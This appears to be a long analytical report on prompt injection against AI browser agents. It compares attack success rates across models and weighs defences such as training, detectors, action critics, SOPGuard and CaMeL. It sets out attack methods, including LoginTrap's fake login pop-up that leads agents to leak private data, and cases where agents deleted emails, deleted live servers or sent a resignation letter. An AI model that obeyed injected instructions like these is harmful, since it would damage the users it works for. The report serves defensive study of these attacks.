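Published attack success rates vary widely. In July 2026 Anthropic measured a rate of zero for Claude Opus 5 in a browser test with its strongest safeguards on. Researchers at Tongji University measured an average of 86% across four other models tested without product safeguards. The attacks also differed, so neither number is a general success rate for browser agents.

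### Anthropic's results

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in four of its tests.

| Published | Model | Attacks | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude, in the pilot of its Chrome extension | 123 test cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | An automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
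| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Attacks by professionals in 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Attacks by professionals in 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 3.7% | 0% |

The August 2025 result, from Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, is for an agent in autonomous mode, which kept only some protections for highly sensitive actions. In one successful attack, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for a mailbox clean-up, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking. Anthropic also tested four kinds of browser-specific attack, which used features such as hidden form fields and tab titles. Its safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero, but 11.2% of attacks in the broader test still succeeded.

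In November, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 against an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work. The pilot's safeguards lowered the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, but an improved set lowered it to 1.4%. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

Newer models then resisted nearly every attack in the automated test, so Anthropic worked with professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to develop new attacks in more complex web environments. A program in each environment checked whether the attack had worked. Anthropic published the results in May 2026 in the system card for Opus 4.8, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests.

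When Opus 4.8 used extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. At least one attempt succeeded in 81 of the 129 environments without safeguards, and in five with them. With extended thinking off, 17.8% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with them.

In the July results, published in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards, in 11 of the 129 environments. None succeeded in auto mode, which combines detectors that scan incoming content with a classifier that can block the agent's actions. Auto mode also reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. The May card gave a rate of 0.5% for the same model, and the rate fell because Anthropic had changed the safeguards.

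Anthropic ran the July test in Claude Cowork. The 3.7% figure is for the model alone, but Cowork customers always have at least the detectors. Anthropic left the setting with detectors but no auto mode out of this comparison.

### Why the results do not form one curve

With safeguards, the four rates fall steadily from 11.2% to zero. Without them, the rates fall from 23.6% to 8.0%, rise to 31.5%, then fall to 3.7%. The attacks got better between November and May, so the rise from 8.0% to 31.5% probably doesn't mean that Claude became four times easier to attack.

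Anthropic later tested Opus 4.5 against the red-teamers' attacks, and the results give a rough idea of how much the measured success rate depends on the choice of test. With the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, 16.7% of attacks succeeded, about 12 times the rate Anthropic had originally published for the same model. Without safeguards, 17.6% succeeded. The safeguards prevented only about one in twenty of the red-teamers' successes, compared with more than four-fifths of the automated attacker's.

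Some of this difference may come from changes in how the rate was measured. Anthropic turned on thinking for the later test and replaced the model that graded the results. But the company says the new grading produces fewer false positives, which should have lowered the rate.

The older test had also become too easy, so Anthropic retired it. None of its attacks succeeded against the company's Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5 models, even without the detectors and classifiers.

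Comparing models on the same test is safer. The May and July cards both use 129 environments and give identical results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, so the attacks were apparently the same. The results below are for models with thinking on and no safeguards.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Environments with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 98 of 129 |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 101 of 129 |
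| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 18 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 9 of 129 |

Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8, which is the best evidence in the series that training can make a model more resistant. The comparison is a little unfair to Opus 4.7, because the red-teamers developed their attacks against that model and Anthropic then reused them on the others. Attacks written for Opus 5 might have succeeded against it more often.

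Newer models are not always safer. Mythos 5 did much worse than Mythos Preview. In a separate test where models operated a whole computer through its screen, 0.46% of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7, 7.14% against Opus 4.8 and 0.54% against Opus 5. Opus 4.8 also did slightly worse than Opus 4.7 in a coding test with safeguards. Anthropic accepted this because it thought Opus 4.8 better balanced resisting attacks with avoiding false alarms.

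### How other developers compare

Comparing companies requires running the same attacks on all of their models. A benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm, comes close to this. Gray Swan built it with Anthropic, other model developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

Participants in a competition tried to make leading models do irreversible harm in 28 scenarios, for example by leaking private data, deleting files or making a payment. The benchmark uses 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic reports how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once within a given number of attempts. Within 15 attempts, the results were:

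- 2.0% for Claude Opus 5
- 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5
- 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8
- 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company
- 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol
- 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the least resistant of the three GPT-5.6 models

A single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. One attempt against Sol was therefore more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

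Anthropic's models were tested without extra safeguards, while other companies' models were tested through their public services, which may have added some. If they did, the gap between the models themselves would be even larger than it appears. Anthropic does not regard the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as directly comparable because that model was a target in the competition that produced the attacks.

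The benchmark also covers coding, using software tools and controlling a computer's screen. These skills overlap with browsing, but the scores are not attack success rates for ChatGPT's browser agent or any other browser product.

OpenAI's figure is harder to use. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. The test covered only connectors, which link the model to outside services, and used known attacks. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, its failure rate was 3.7%, the same as for Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser test, but the match is a coincidence because the two companies used different attacks on different tasks.

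VentureBeat also found that Google and Meta gave no comparable number in the cards it examined. This leaves their customers with less information, but it does not mean that Google's and Meta's agents are easier to attack.

### What repeated attempts do to the rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

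1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

because (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all of them fail. For Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, p is 0.2%. With 15 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, but the measured rate was 2.0%. The gap is larger for models that fail more often.

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, by the formula | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
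| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Rounding does not explain the difference. Even if the true rate for Opus 5 on one attempt were 0.15%, the formula would still give 2.2%.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in one scenario and never in another. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts a 40% chance of success within ten attempts. The actual chance is 65% in the first scenario and still zero in the second, which averages about 33%.

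Opus 5's failures in the browser test were concentrated in the same way. About 48 of the 1,290 attempts succeeded (3.7%). These successes affected only 11 environments, compared with the roughly 40 expected if every attempt had been equally likely to work. In those 11, the attacks worked about 44% of the time. An attacker who found one of these environments would therefore have had a much higher chance of success than the 3.7% average, at least against the model without safeguards.

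Older results show that an attack's chance of success can rise quickly with repeated attempts. The Decoder reported that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single attack against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern in the Opus 4.6 system card, from a test in which the model controlled a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

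The formula overstates the risk in all of these cases, though an adaptive attacker could still do better than it predicts.

It is uncertain how many attempts a real attacker gets. Anthropic thinks its tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenario and try many times. It argues that criminals usually don't know how their target has set up the agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is reasonable for attacks on a company's private system, but less convincing for a browser extension on general sale, because attackers can buy a subscription and practise on their own accounts. They can also put several payloads on one page, as the creator of the fake advertisement with 24 injection attempts did.

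### What a small rate means at scale

Anthropic tells users of Claude in Chrome that the success rate against Opus 4.8 is below 0.08% in its internal testing. For one person who meets a handful of malicious pages in a year, this is a small risk. For a company whose agents serve millions of people, it may not be. If those agents met 10 million malicious instructions, the expected number of successes would be

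10,000,000 × 0.0008 = 8,000

The figure of 10 million is only an illustration. In the October 2025 web archive, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection, so agents would have to read about 1.2 trillion randomly chosen pages to encounter 10 million injections. Most of the injections in the archive were not malicious. Email could raise the number of injections agents encounter much faster, since a spammer can send the same payload to millions of inboxes at little cost.

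The 0.08% is also uncertain. If it comes from the single success in 1,290 attempts in the July system card, as the matching numbers suggest, the true rate for similar attacks could plausibly be from 0.002% to 0.4%, or about 200 to 43,000 successes in 10 million encounters. Even this range assumes that the attempts were independent and that criminals' attacks would be about as good as the red-teamers'.

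Some successful attacks do much more harm than others. Eight thousand of them would be a major incident if they stole email accounts, but only a nuisance if they made slightly wrong form entries. In the same browser test, 0.3% of attacks on Fable 5 got past both the detectors and the classifier. Anthropic checked these by hand and said they were all in low-severity scenarios.

### LoginTrap

Some of the highest success rates in recent research come from an attack that resembles ordinary phishing. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a web page could get an agent to log in when its task did not require it, and then to hand over private information.

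They copied 80 real web pages from five areas, including travel and shopping, and paired them with 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding information or comparing products. The attack then worked as follows:

1. The agent opens the copied page to carry out the user's task.
2. A pop-up presents logging in as a necessary step before the agent can continue. It also has a close button.
3. If the agent clicks the login button, it reaches a login page controlled by the attacker, with text that fits the original site.
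4. The agent fills in the form with personal details that the user supplied along with the task.

The attacker does not need to know the user's task or which model the agent uses. GPT-4o generated several versions of the pop-up for each page. Two model evaluators, one of them prompted to be wary of suspicious instructions, then predicted whether an agent would click. If a version failed, the software revised it and tried again.

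The researchers first tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in Browser Use, an open-source browser agent. On average, the agents clicked the fake login button in 93% of tasks and entered private data in 86%. Each of the 80 pages led to at least one theft within nine attempts. Against Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, the first attempt usually succeeded.

Guo and colleagues then kept GPT-4o as the model and compared three agent programs. The attack's success rate averaged 79% and ranged from 68% to 89%. Skyvern, one of the three, has a separate component that checks the agent's progress. They suggest that the resulting persistence may have helped the attack, because once the agent had accepted the login as part of its task, it worked carefully to complete it.

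Anthropic's November 2025 results also include Claude Sonnet 4. Without safeguards, the automated attacker succeeded against it 13.8% of the time. The two tests counted different things, but the contrast again suggests that the success rate against a model depends heavily on the attack. A login request looks like a normal obstacle on the web, so an agent may accept it more readily than an instruction unrelated to its task.

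These rates probably overstate the danger to users of leading browser agents today. Guo and colleagues tested none of the flagship models from mid-2026 and no commercial browser product with its full safeguards. The attacker also controlled the entire page, and a real attacker would first have to get the agent to visit it. The agent already had the private data in its instructions, which made the last step easier. But the results are directly relevant to developers who build their own agents on cheaper or older models.

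### Has Opus 5 solved the problem?

After Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlighted a result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios. According to the article, this result holds only with auto mode on.

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, with thinking on or off. There is good reason to take this result seriously. Professionals wrote the attacks, which had succeeded against the unprotected Opus 4.8 in 81 environments. Anthropic also chose environments in which the model would always see the payload, and gave the attacker ten attempts in each.

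But even if the 129 environments were a random sample of all the situations an agent might face, zero successes would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of those situations, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic selected the environments, so they were not a random sample.

A more serious problem is that Opus 5 apparently faced a fixed set of attacks. The red-teamers revised their attacks in response to Opus 4.7, and Anthropic calls the evaluation adaptive, but it does not describe anyone revising them against Opus 5 in auto mode. Anthropic warns in the same system card that fixed sets of known attacks can give a "false sense of security", and cites Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks beat defences that had stopped nearly all of a fixed set.

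Anthropic also adds successful attacks to a library that it uses to train later models and safeguards. It kept the 129 environments out of training, but Opus 5 may still have learned from similar attacks. Training on past attacks is sensible, but it makes the test a weaker guide to new kinds of attack. Opus 4.5's rate of 1.4% also looked less reassuring after Anthropic tried stronger attacks.

Some attacks on Opus 5 succeeded outside the browser, though Anthropic tested those settings with the detectors alone and not with auto mode. Attacks succeeded in 4 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts when the model wrote code, and in 1 of 14 when it operated a whole computer.

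Another reason for caution is that, in Zenity's August 2026 demonstrations, a malicious email led Claude in Chrome to give away access to several accounts. A determined researcher could therefore break the product in at least one configuration. The demonstrations don't include a success rate, and Zenity may have done the work before Opus 5 was available, so they don't directly contradict Anthropic's result.

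Much of the disagreement is about the word "solved". OpenAI was referring to a complete fix when it wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. No finite test can demonstrate a complete fix, and Anthropic, which still describes prompt injection as "a moving target", does not claim one. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Opus 5 in auto mode stops the attacks Anthropic's red-teamers had found by mid-2026.

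A live contest would be a better test of new attacks. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic and Gray Swan held a one-week bug bounty with 12 scenarios, four of them in a browser. Red-teamers attacked the models directly, without knowing which was which, and could change their approach after each failure. Opus 4.8 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic tested its models without the safeguards it adds in its products. A similar contest for Opus 5 was still in preparation when Anthropic published the July system card. That contest would have to include auto mode to test the claim that the problem is solved.

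## What can the defences do, and what do they leave open?

Developers can train a model to resist injected instructions, scan pages for attacks, check what the agent is about to do and limit what it can access. Training and scanning make a successful attack less likely but never rule it out. Some limits hold even after an attacker has fooled the model, but they also stop the agent from doing things its user may want.

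### Training the model

In this kind of training, a developer gives the model an ordinary task involving a page or email that contains an injected instruction. The developer rewards the model if it finishes the task and ignores the injected instruction. After many examples, the model becomes more likely to do the same with new pages. The developer needs a steady supply of new attacks, because a model learns little from attacks it already resists.

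Anthropic collects attacks from automated attackers, outside red-teamers and its monitoring of real use. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google's staff reproduce each new attack and then use software to generate variants of it for training and testing.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack its own browser agent. The attacker learned by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely:

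1. The attacker writes a possible injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker studies the record, revises the injection and tries again, often several times, before it settles on a final version.
4. The success or failure of the final version shapes how the attacker behaves in later rounds.

OpenAI chose this method partly because a harmful task such as a bank transfer can take the agent dozens of steps, and it is only clear at the end whether the attack worked. The company also has an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot see the agent's full reasoning.

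In one attack that the system found, the user has a malicious email in their inbox and asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent reads the email, follows the instruction in it and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent, focusing on attacks that had worked against the old one, and released it to all Atlas users. The company reported that its automated attacker had found strategies that did not appear in its human red-teaming or in outside reports, but it published no success rates from before and after the training. Anthropic has published better evidence that training can help. In its current browser test, without extra safeguards, 17.6% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 3.8% for the newer Opus 5.

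Training a model to resist injections adds no warnings or delays for the user, but resistance to known attacks may not carry over to revised ones. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,024 tasks. Injections of the kind found on live websites succeeded in at most 4% of tasks. When an automated attacker could revise each injection up to 63 times, using the agent's responses as feedback, the share of tasks with at least one success rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five models.

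Many of those successes only corrupted the agent's answer. Attacks that had to change something, such as by altering a file or sending a message, succeeded in 8% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5. Training therefore seems to protect better against harmful actions than against false answers, at least in these two models.

### Scanning pages for attacks

A detector reads a page before or while the agent uses it and estimates whether the page contains an injection. It can miss an attack or raise a false alarm, and adjusting it to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other.

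Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Perplexity, built a large test of this trade-off. They started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three language models voted on whether each page contained a real injection. The researchers kept the injected text and rewrote the rest of the page to protect privacy. They also made a copy without the injection, so that a detector could not score well just by learning which topics or layouts are common on malicious pages.

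The collection has 38,675 pairs of pages, of which 32,187 contain injections from live websites. These numbers don't show how common injections are, because software had already picked out suspicious pages.

The table below gives results for six of the detectors. The F1 score combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. The ranges cover three text versions of each page: its code, simplified text, and the accessibility tree, which is a structured description that browsers produce for screen readers.

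| Detector | F1 score | Clean pages flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model trained for this job | 93.0–98.3 | 1.4–7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.3–91.6 | 13.8–15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.0–89.7 | 19.1–21.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.4–86.5 | 3.8–4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.8–73.9 | 66.9–71.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8–26.2 | 1.4–6.5% |

BrowseSafe-Guard, which the researchers trained on other pages from the same collection, beat much larger general models. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $19 for the leading commercial models. The low cost is useful because a browser may have to scan every page.

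How well detectors worked depended on the form of the page. In the simplified text version, their detection rate fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for some subtle attacks, such as those that try to change the agent's role or preferences, but by only about 4 points for blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions. Some models did even worse on screenshots. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score fell from 78 on its best text version to 38 on screenshots, although a version of BrowseSafe-Guard trained on images scored 93.

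The pages come from 12 types of website, including news sites, forums, shared documents and email, and cover dozens of languages. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection shares no language with the surrounding page. But Chen and colleagues report their scores by page version, not by website type or language. About 89% of the attacked pages have an injection at least partly in English, so a high average could hide poor results in other languages.

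A detector may also do worse on pages that its developers did not collect. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on their own set of pages. The earlier BrowseSafe model missed between 41% and 64% of the attacked pages, depending on the type of site. Two others, WebSentinel and WARD, missed at most 2% but wrongly flagged between 6% and 47% of clean pages.

False alarms matter more than these percentages suggest because injections are rare. In the October 2025 web archive, about eight pages in a million contained one. If BrowseSafe-Guard scanned a million such pages in their original code and flagged 1.35% of the clean ones, it would raise

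1,000,000 × 0.0135 = 13,500

false alarms to catch at most eight injections. The true number could be quite different, since the test's clean pages were not a random sample of the web and agents don't browse at random. Still, a detector that blocked every page it flagged would mostly be blocking harmless pages.

Chen and colleagues measured the protection and the drawbacks with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the agent. BrowseSafe-Guard scanned each page first and replaced it with a notice if it detected an injection.

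| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injections succeed | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| At least one success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| At least one success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Agent completes the user's task when there is no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked about 95% of pages with original injections, but an attacker who kept revising usually found a version that it missed. The detector slowed these attacks, which could matter if the browser's developer notices the failed attempts. It also stopped the agent from completing about one in 15 of the harmless tasks it would otherwise have completed.

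A product can make false alarms less disruptive by reacting less strongly to each alarm. When Anthropic's detectors, called probes, find a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and check with the user if necessary. A false alarm then makes Claude more cautious or leads it to ask the user a question, but Claude still reads the page.

A separate detector is useful even if the agent's own model can recognise attacks when asked, because the model may still obey them while working on something else. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, in separate runs, to carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same injection in the classification test. The researchers counted any move towards the injected instruction as following it, so these cases include minor lapses.

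### Checking actions and asking the user

An action check examines what the agent is about to do. If the user asked for a summary and the agent tries to send an email, the action is suspicious no matter how convincing the page was.

Claude in Chrome uses a classifier to compare each action with the user's request. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar component for Gemini in Chrome, called the User Alignment Critic. Gemini reads the page and proposes an action, such as adding a T-shirt to the shopping basket. The critic, a separate model, approves or rejects it. If the critic rejects the action, Gemini has to plan again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

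The critic sees only a description of the proposed action, not the page's raw content, so an attacker can't use a web page to give it instructions directly, as he could with a detector that reads the page. But the critic also knows less about the situation. If the user wants a T-shirt and a malicious page steers Gemini to a dishonest seller, adding the shirt to the basket may look reasonable to the critic. LoginTrap exploited the same weakness in agents by presenting its fake login as a normal step in the user's task.

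An action check also doesn't stop the agent from giving a false answer. If a page leads the agent to recommend a bad investment, it is the user who invests, so there is no agent action to check.

Some products ask the user before important actions. According to Parker, Chrome requires confirmation before the agent opens any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information. It also asks before signing in with a saved password, which the model can't read directly. For purchases, payments and messages, the agent tries to pause and get permission, or asks the user to complete the step.

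The list of sensitive sites is a fixed rule, so an injected instruction can't override it. On unfamiliar sites, the browser relies partly on a model to recognise consequential actions, and the model can make mistakes. A stricter product could block whole categories of website, which would prevent both attackers and the user from using the agent there.

Organisations can set their own limits. Anthropic lets administrators on its Enterprise plans restrict Claude to approved domains. If a company allows only its own supplier portal, the agent cannot open malicious pages elsewhere on the web, but if the company also allows webmail, an attacker can still reach the agent by email.

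A confirmation request only works if the user reads it. Suppose an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in a thousand is malicious. The user would approve harmless requests for about 50 days, on average, before a malicious one appeared. By then, many people would probably be approving requests without reading them. Nobody seems to have published data on how often users of browser agents do this.

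Asking users for approval less often may be the best way to keep them attentive. In Claude in Chrome, the classifier now approves actions it rates as safe, unless the user switches this off. Users have more reason to read the requests that remain, but they have to trust the classifier with decisions that a person used to make.

### A same-origin policy for agents

The ordinary same-origin policy doesn't stop an agent from reading private data on one site and typing it into another. Wang and colleagues propose a version that does, called SOPGuard, and have built it into BrowserOS.

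Suppose a user asks the agent to check an order in an online shop and then to reply to a comment on Reddit. An attacker wrote the comment, which contains an instruction to include the user's home address. SOPGuard works as follows:

1. **Label what the agent reads.** When the agent reads the order page, SOPGuard stores the text with a label that records the shop's origin.
2. **Pass the labels on.** The agent may summarise or reword the order. SOPGuard asks the model which stored items the new text came from, and gives the new text all of their labels.
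3. **Compare the labels with the destination.** Before the agent types its reply, SOPGuard checks the labels on the text. If any of them differs from Reddit's origin, SOPGuard stops the agent.
4. **Ask the user.** A message names the two origins and offers a choice between approving and denying the transfer.

The second step is the hardest. A simpler system could label each new piece of text with every site the agent had visited. It would need no judgement from a model, but it would interrupt the user constantly. A comment based entirely on a Reddit thread would trigger a warning because the agent had visited the shop earlier.

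The researchers compared SOPGuard's labels with correct labels worked out by people. They divided the number of labels the two sets shared by the total number of distinct labels across both, so a perfect match scores 1. GPT-5.4 and o3, another OpenAI model, scored at least 0.955 with two to ten sites. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower.

For the attack tests, the researchers paired ten kinds of site with private data, such as banks and pharmacies, with five places where an agent might leak it, such as Reddit and Google Forms. They used both handwritten injections and ones that a program had improved through repeated attempts. Without SOPGuard, handwritten injections made BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 leak data in between a few per cent and 100% of runs, depending on the pair of sites. SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero.

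Users could still lose data despite this zero, because Wang and colleagues do not count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it. The result shows how reliably SOPGuard paused to request approval, but not how many people would have clicked "Approve".

The researchers also tried injections meant to make the model label the private text as coming from the destination page, so that SOPGuard would detect no difference in origin. Handwritten versions barely increased the violation rate. Versions improved by a program increased it slightly, but needed many more attempts. SOPGuard therefore still depends on a model that an attacker can influence, although the attacker now has to make the model both send the private text and mislabel its source.

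Its exact promise is that if the labels are correct and the user refuses, the agent cannot type text from one site into another. This leaves several other attacks open:

- The agent can leak data within one site, for example from a user's private settings to their public profile.
- It can delete files or buy something without moving any data between sites.
- It can open a web address that contains stolen data. SOPGuard checks text that the agent types or enters in a form, so a developer would also have to cover addresses.

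Tasks took between 2% and 6% longer with the defence in place, and the extra calls to the model added an expense that the researchers did not quantify. They found no statistically significant loss of ability on four sets of tasks, though with five runs per comparison they could have missed a small one.

These measurements don't capture how annoying the interruptions are. People often want an agent to work across sites, for instance to send a friend the delivery details of an order, and SOPGuard would ask for approval. A browser could remember approvals, but each one it remembered would give an attacker another route.

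### Limiting the agent to relevant sites

Chrome's design restricts which sites an agent can use for a task. Parker calls the permitted sites "origin sets" and divides them into those that Gemini may only read and those where it may also click and type. If a user wants the ingredients for a recipe, the agent might be allowed to read the recipe site and fill a basket on the supermarket's site, but it would have no access to the user's email.

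A separate component decides whether a site is relevant to the task, and like the critic it has no access to untrusted web content. It must approve any new site before Gemini opens it. The browser can also hide embedded frames that come from unrelated sites, such as adverts, so that an injection in one never reaches the model. Under another fixed rule, Gemini can open an address it has written itself only if the address is known and public, which makes it harder to hide stolen data in an address.

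If the component chooses the sites well and the browser enforces the choice, a fooled agent can't use the user's accounts on other sites, but it can still do harm on the permitted ones. The component is also a model that judges relevance, so it could admit a site it should have kept out.

In December 2025, Google had built only a simpler version, which tracked the sites where the agent could both read and act but had no separate set of read-only sites. Parker gave no attack success rates. Eight months later, Zenity published demonstrations of Gemini in Chrome deleting live servers after reading false entries in the browsing history. A limit on sites would not have prevented this if the cloud provider's site was relevant to the user's task.

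### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, is meant to provide a stronger guarantee. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a client's address in an email and send the client a report. A planning model sees only this request and writes a short program to open the email, extract the address and send the report there. A second model reads the email and returns the address, but it cannot call tools or change the program. Ordinary software then carries out the steps.

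If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's files, nothing happens, because the program has no step for deleting files. The planning model never receives the instruction, so its wording doesn't matter. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity, which means untrusted text can't add steps to the plan.

The attacker can still supply false information for the steps already in the plan. He might get the second model to return his own address instead of the client's, and the software would then send him the report. CaMeL therefore also labels each piece of data with its source and applies security policies. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these as small functions that examine a tool call and its inputs, then allow or deny it. A policy could refuse to send a confidential report to an address that came from an untrusted email. But somebody has to write a policy for each case,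 and *CaMeLoT* criticises the policies for applying to only one moment at a time, which makes it hard to set rules for a whole sequence of actions.

According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to teams of agents, untrusted text can also determine which of several planned paths the software takes, but it cannot create a new one.

This works best when the planner can predict what will happen. A browser agent normally looks at the page after every click to decide what to do next, but a CaMeL planner is not allowed to see it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by having the planner write out every likely situation in advance. The plan might include one path if a cookie notice appears and another if it doesn't. A second model looks at the screen and supplies the information the plan needs, such as where a button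 is.

Plans for tasks on a computer screen averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches in an earlier test with simple email and calendar tools. Roughly half of the steps in the longer plans were fallbacks that never ran. The system kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models had without the restriction. Some smaller models improved, by as much as 19%, perhaps because a detailed plan helped them.

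Long plans also give an attacker more branches to choose from. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advert. The agent's plan included a step to close cookie notices, so the agent was following its plan when it clicked on the advert and landed on a site the attacker controlled. Policies help less here than with email, because the same click could close a notice or confirm a payment, depending on what is at that point on the screen. The researchers suggest comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or asking a second model to check, but these too only make an attack less likely to succeed.

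CaMeL also rules out some useful requests. For example, a user can't tell an agent to do whatever an email asks, because the steps are in untrusted text that the planner must not read.

### Lowering the odds or limiting the damage

The expected loss from prompt injection depends on how many attacks an agent faces, how often they succeed and how much harm each success does. Training and detection reduce the success rate. Origin sets, SOPGuard and CaMeL mostly reduce what an attacker can gain by fooling the model.

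Limits on what the agent can do are the better basis for preventing serious harm. An attacker can reword an injection until it gets past a detector, but no wording can add a step to a CaMeL plan. A developer can also work out what a fixed rule prevents by reading it, whereas tests of a trained model cover only the attacks testers tried.

Limits on what a browser agent can do are not enough to make it both useful and safe. Tight limits prevent it from handling unexpected pages or moving information between sites, while limits loose enough for everyday work still allow many harmful actions. For example, an agent with permission to send email can send the wrong email, and only a well-trained model, an action check or an attentive user is likely to prevent that.

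Developers therefore combine the two strategies. Parker describes Chrome's system as a mixture of fixed rules and layers that work most of the time. Developers also combine them because rules are faster to change. Gavish explains that Google can change a rule through a simple configuration update, for example to block a particular attack, while retraining a model takes longer. The rule can protect users until the more general defence is ready. OpenAI also uses the attacks it discovers both to retrain the agent and to improve the safeguards around it.

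Several layers of defence are safer than one, but their failure rates can't simply be multiplied. If a detector misses 5% of attacks and the model follows 5%, the combined rate would be 0.25% only if the two failures were independent. An adaptive attacker looks for a single payload that beats both. In the test with BrowseSafe-Guard, 848 of the 862 successful attacks beat both.

How much access an agent should have depends on the task, and users can sometimes choose. OpenAI recommends running the agent logged out whenever a task doesn't need the user's accounts, and giving it a specific job instead of telling it to take whatever action is needed. Someone comparing hotel prices loses almost nothing by logging out, and an attacker who fools the agent then has no account to take over. But an agent can't help with an inbox without access to it, so the other defences matter much more there.

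## How does it compare with the other risks of AI browsers?

Prompt injection is among the easiest attacks on an AI browser to attempt and among the hardest to fix, but malicious extensions and phishing have done more known harm. Other risks include ordinary software flaws and agents that exceed their task without any attacker involved.

### Malicious extensions

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a browser, such as ad blocking. In September 2026, Forever Security, the company that investigated the file in the Downloads folder, described BragJack, a way for an extension to take over a browser's built-in AI. It worked to different degrees on Gemini Live in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome.

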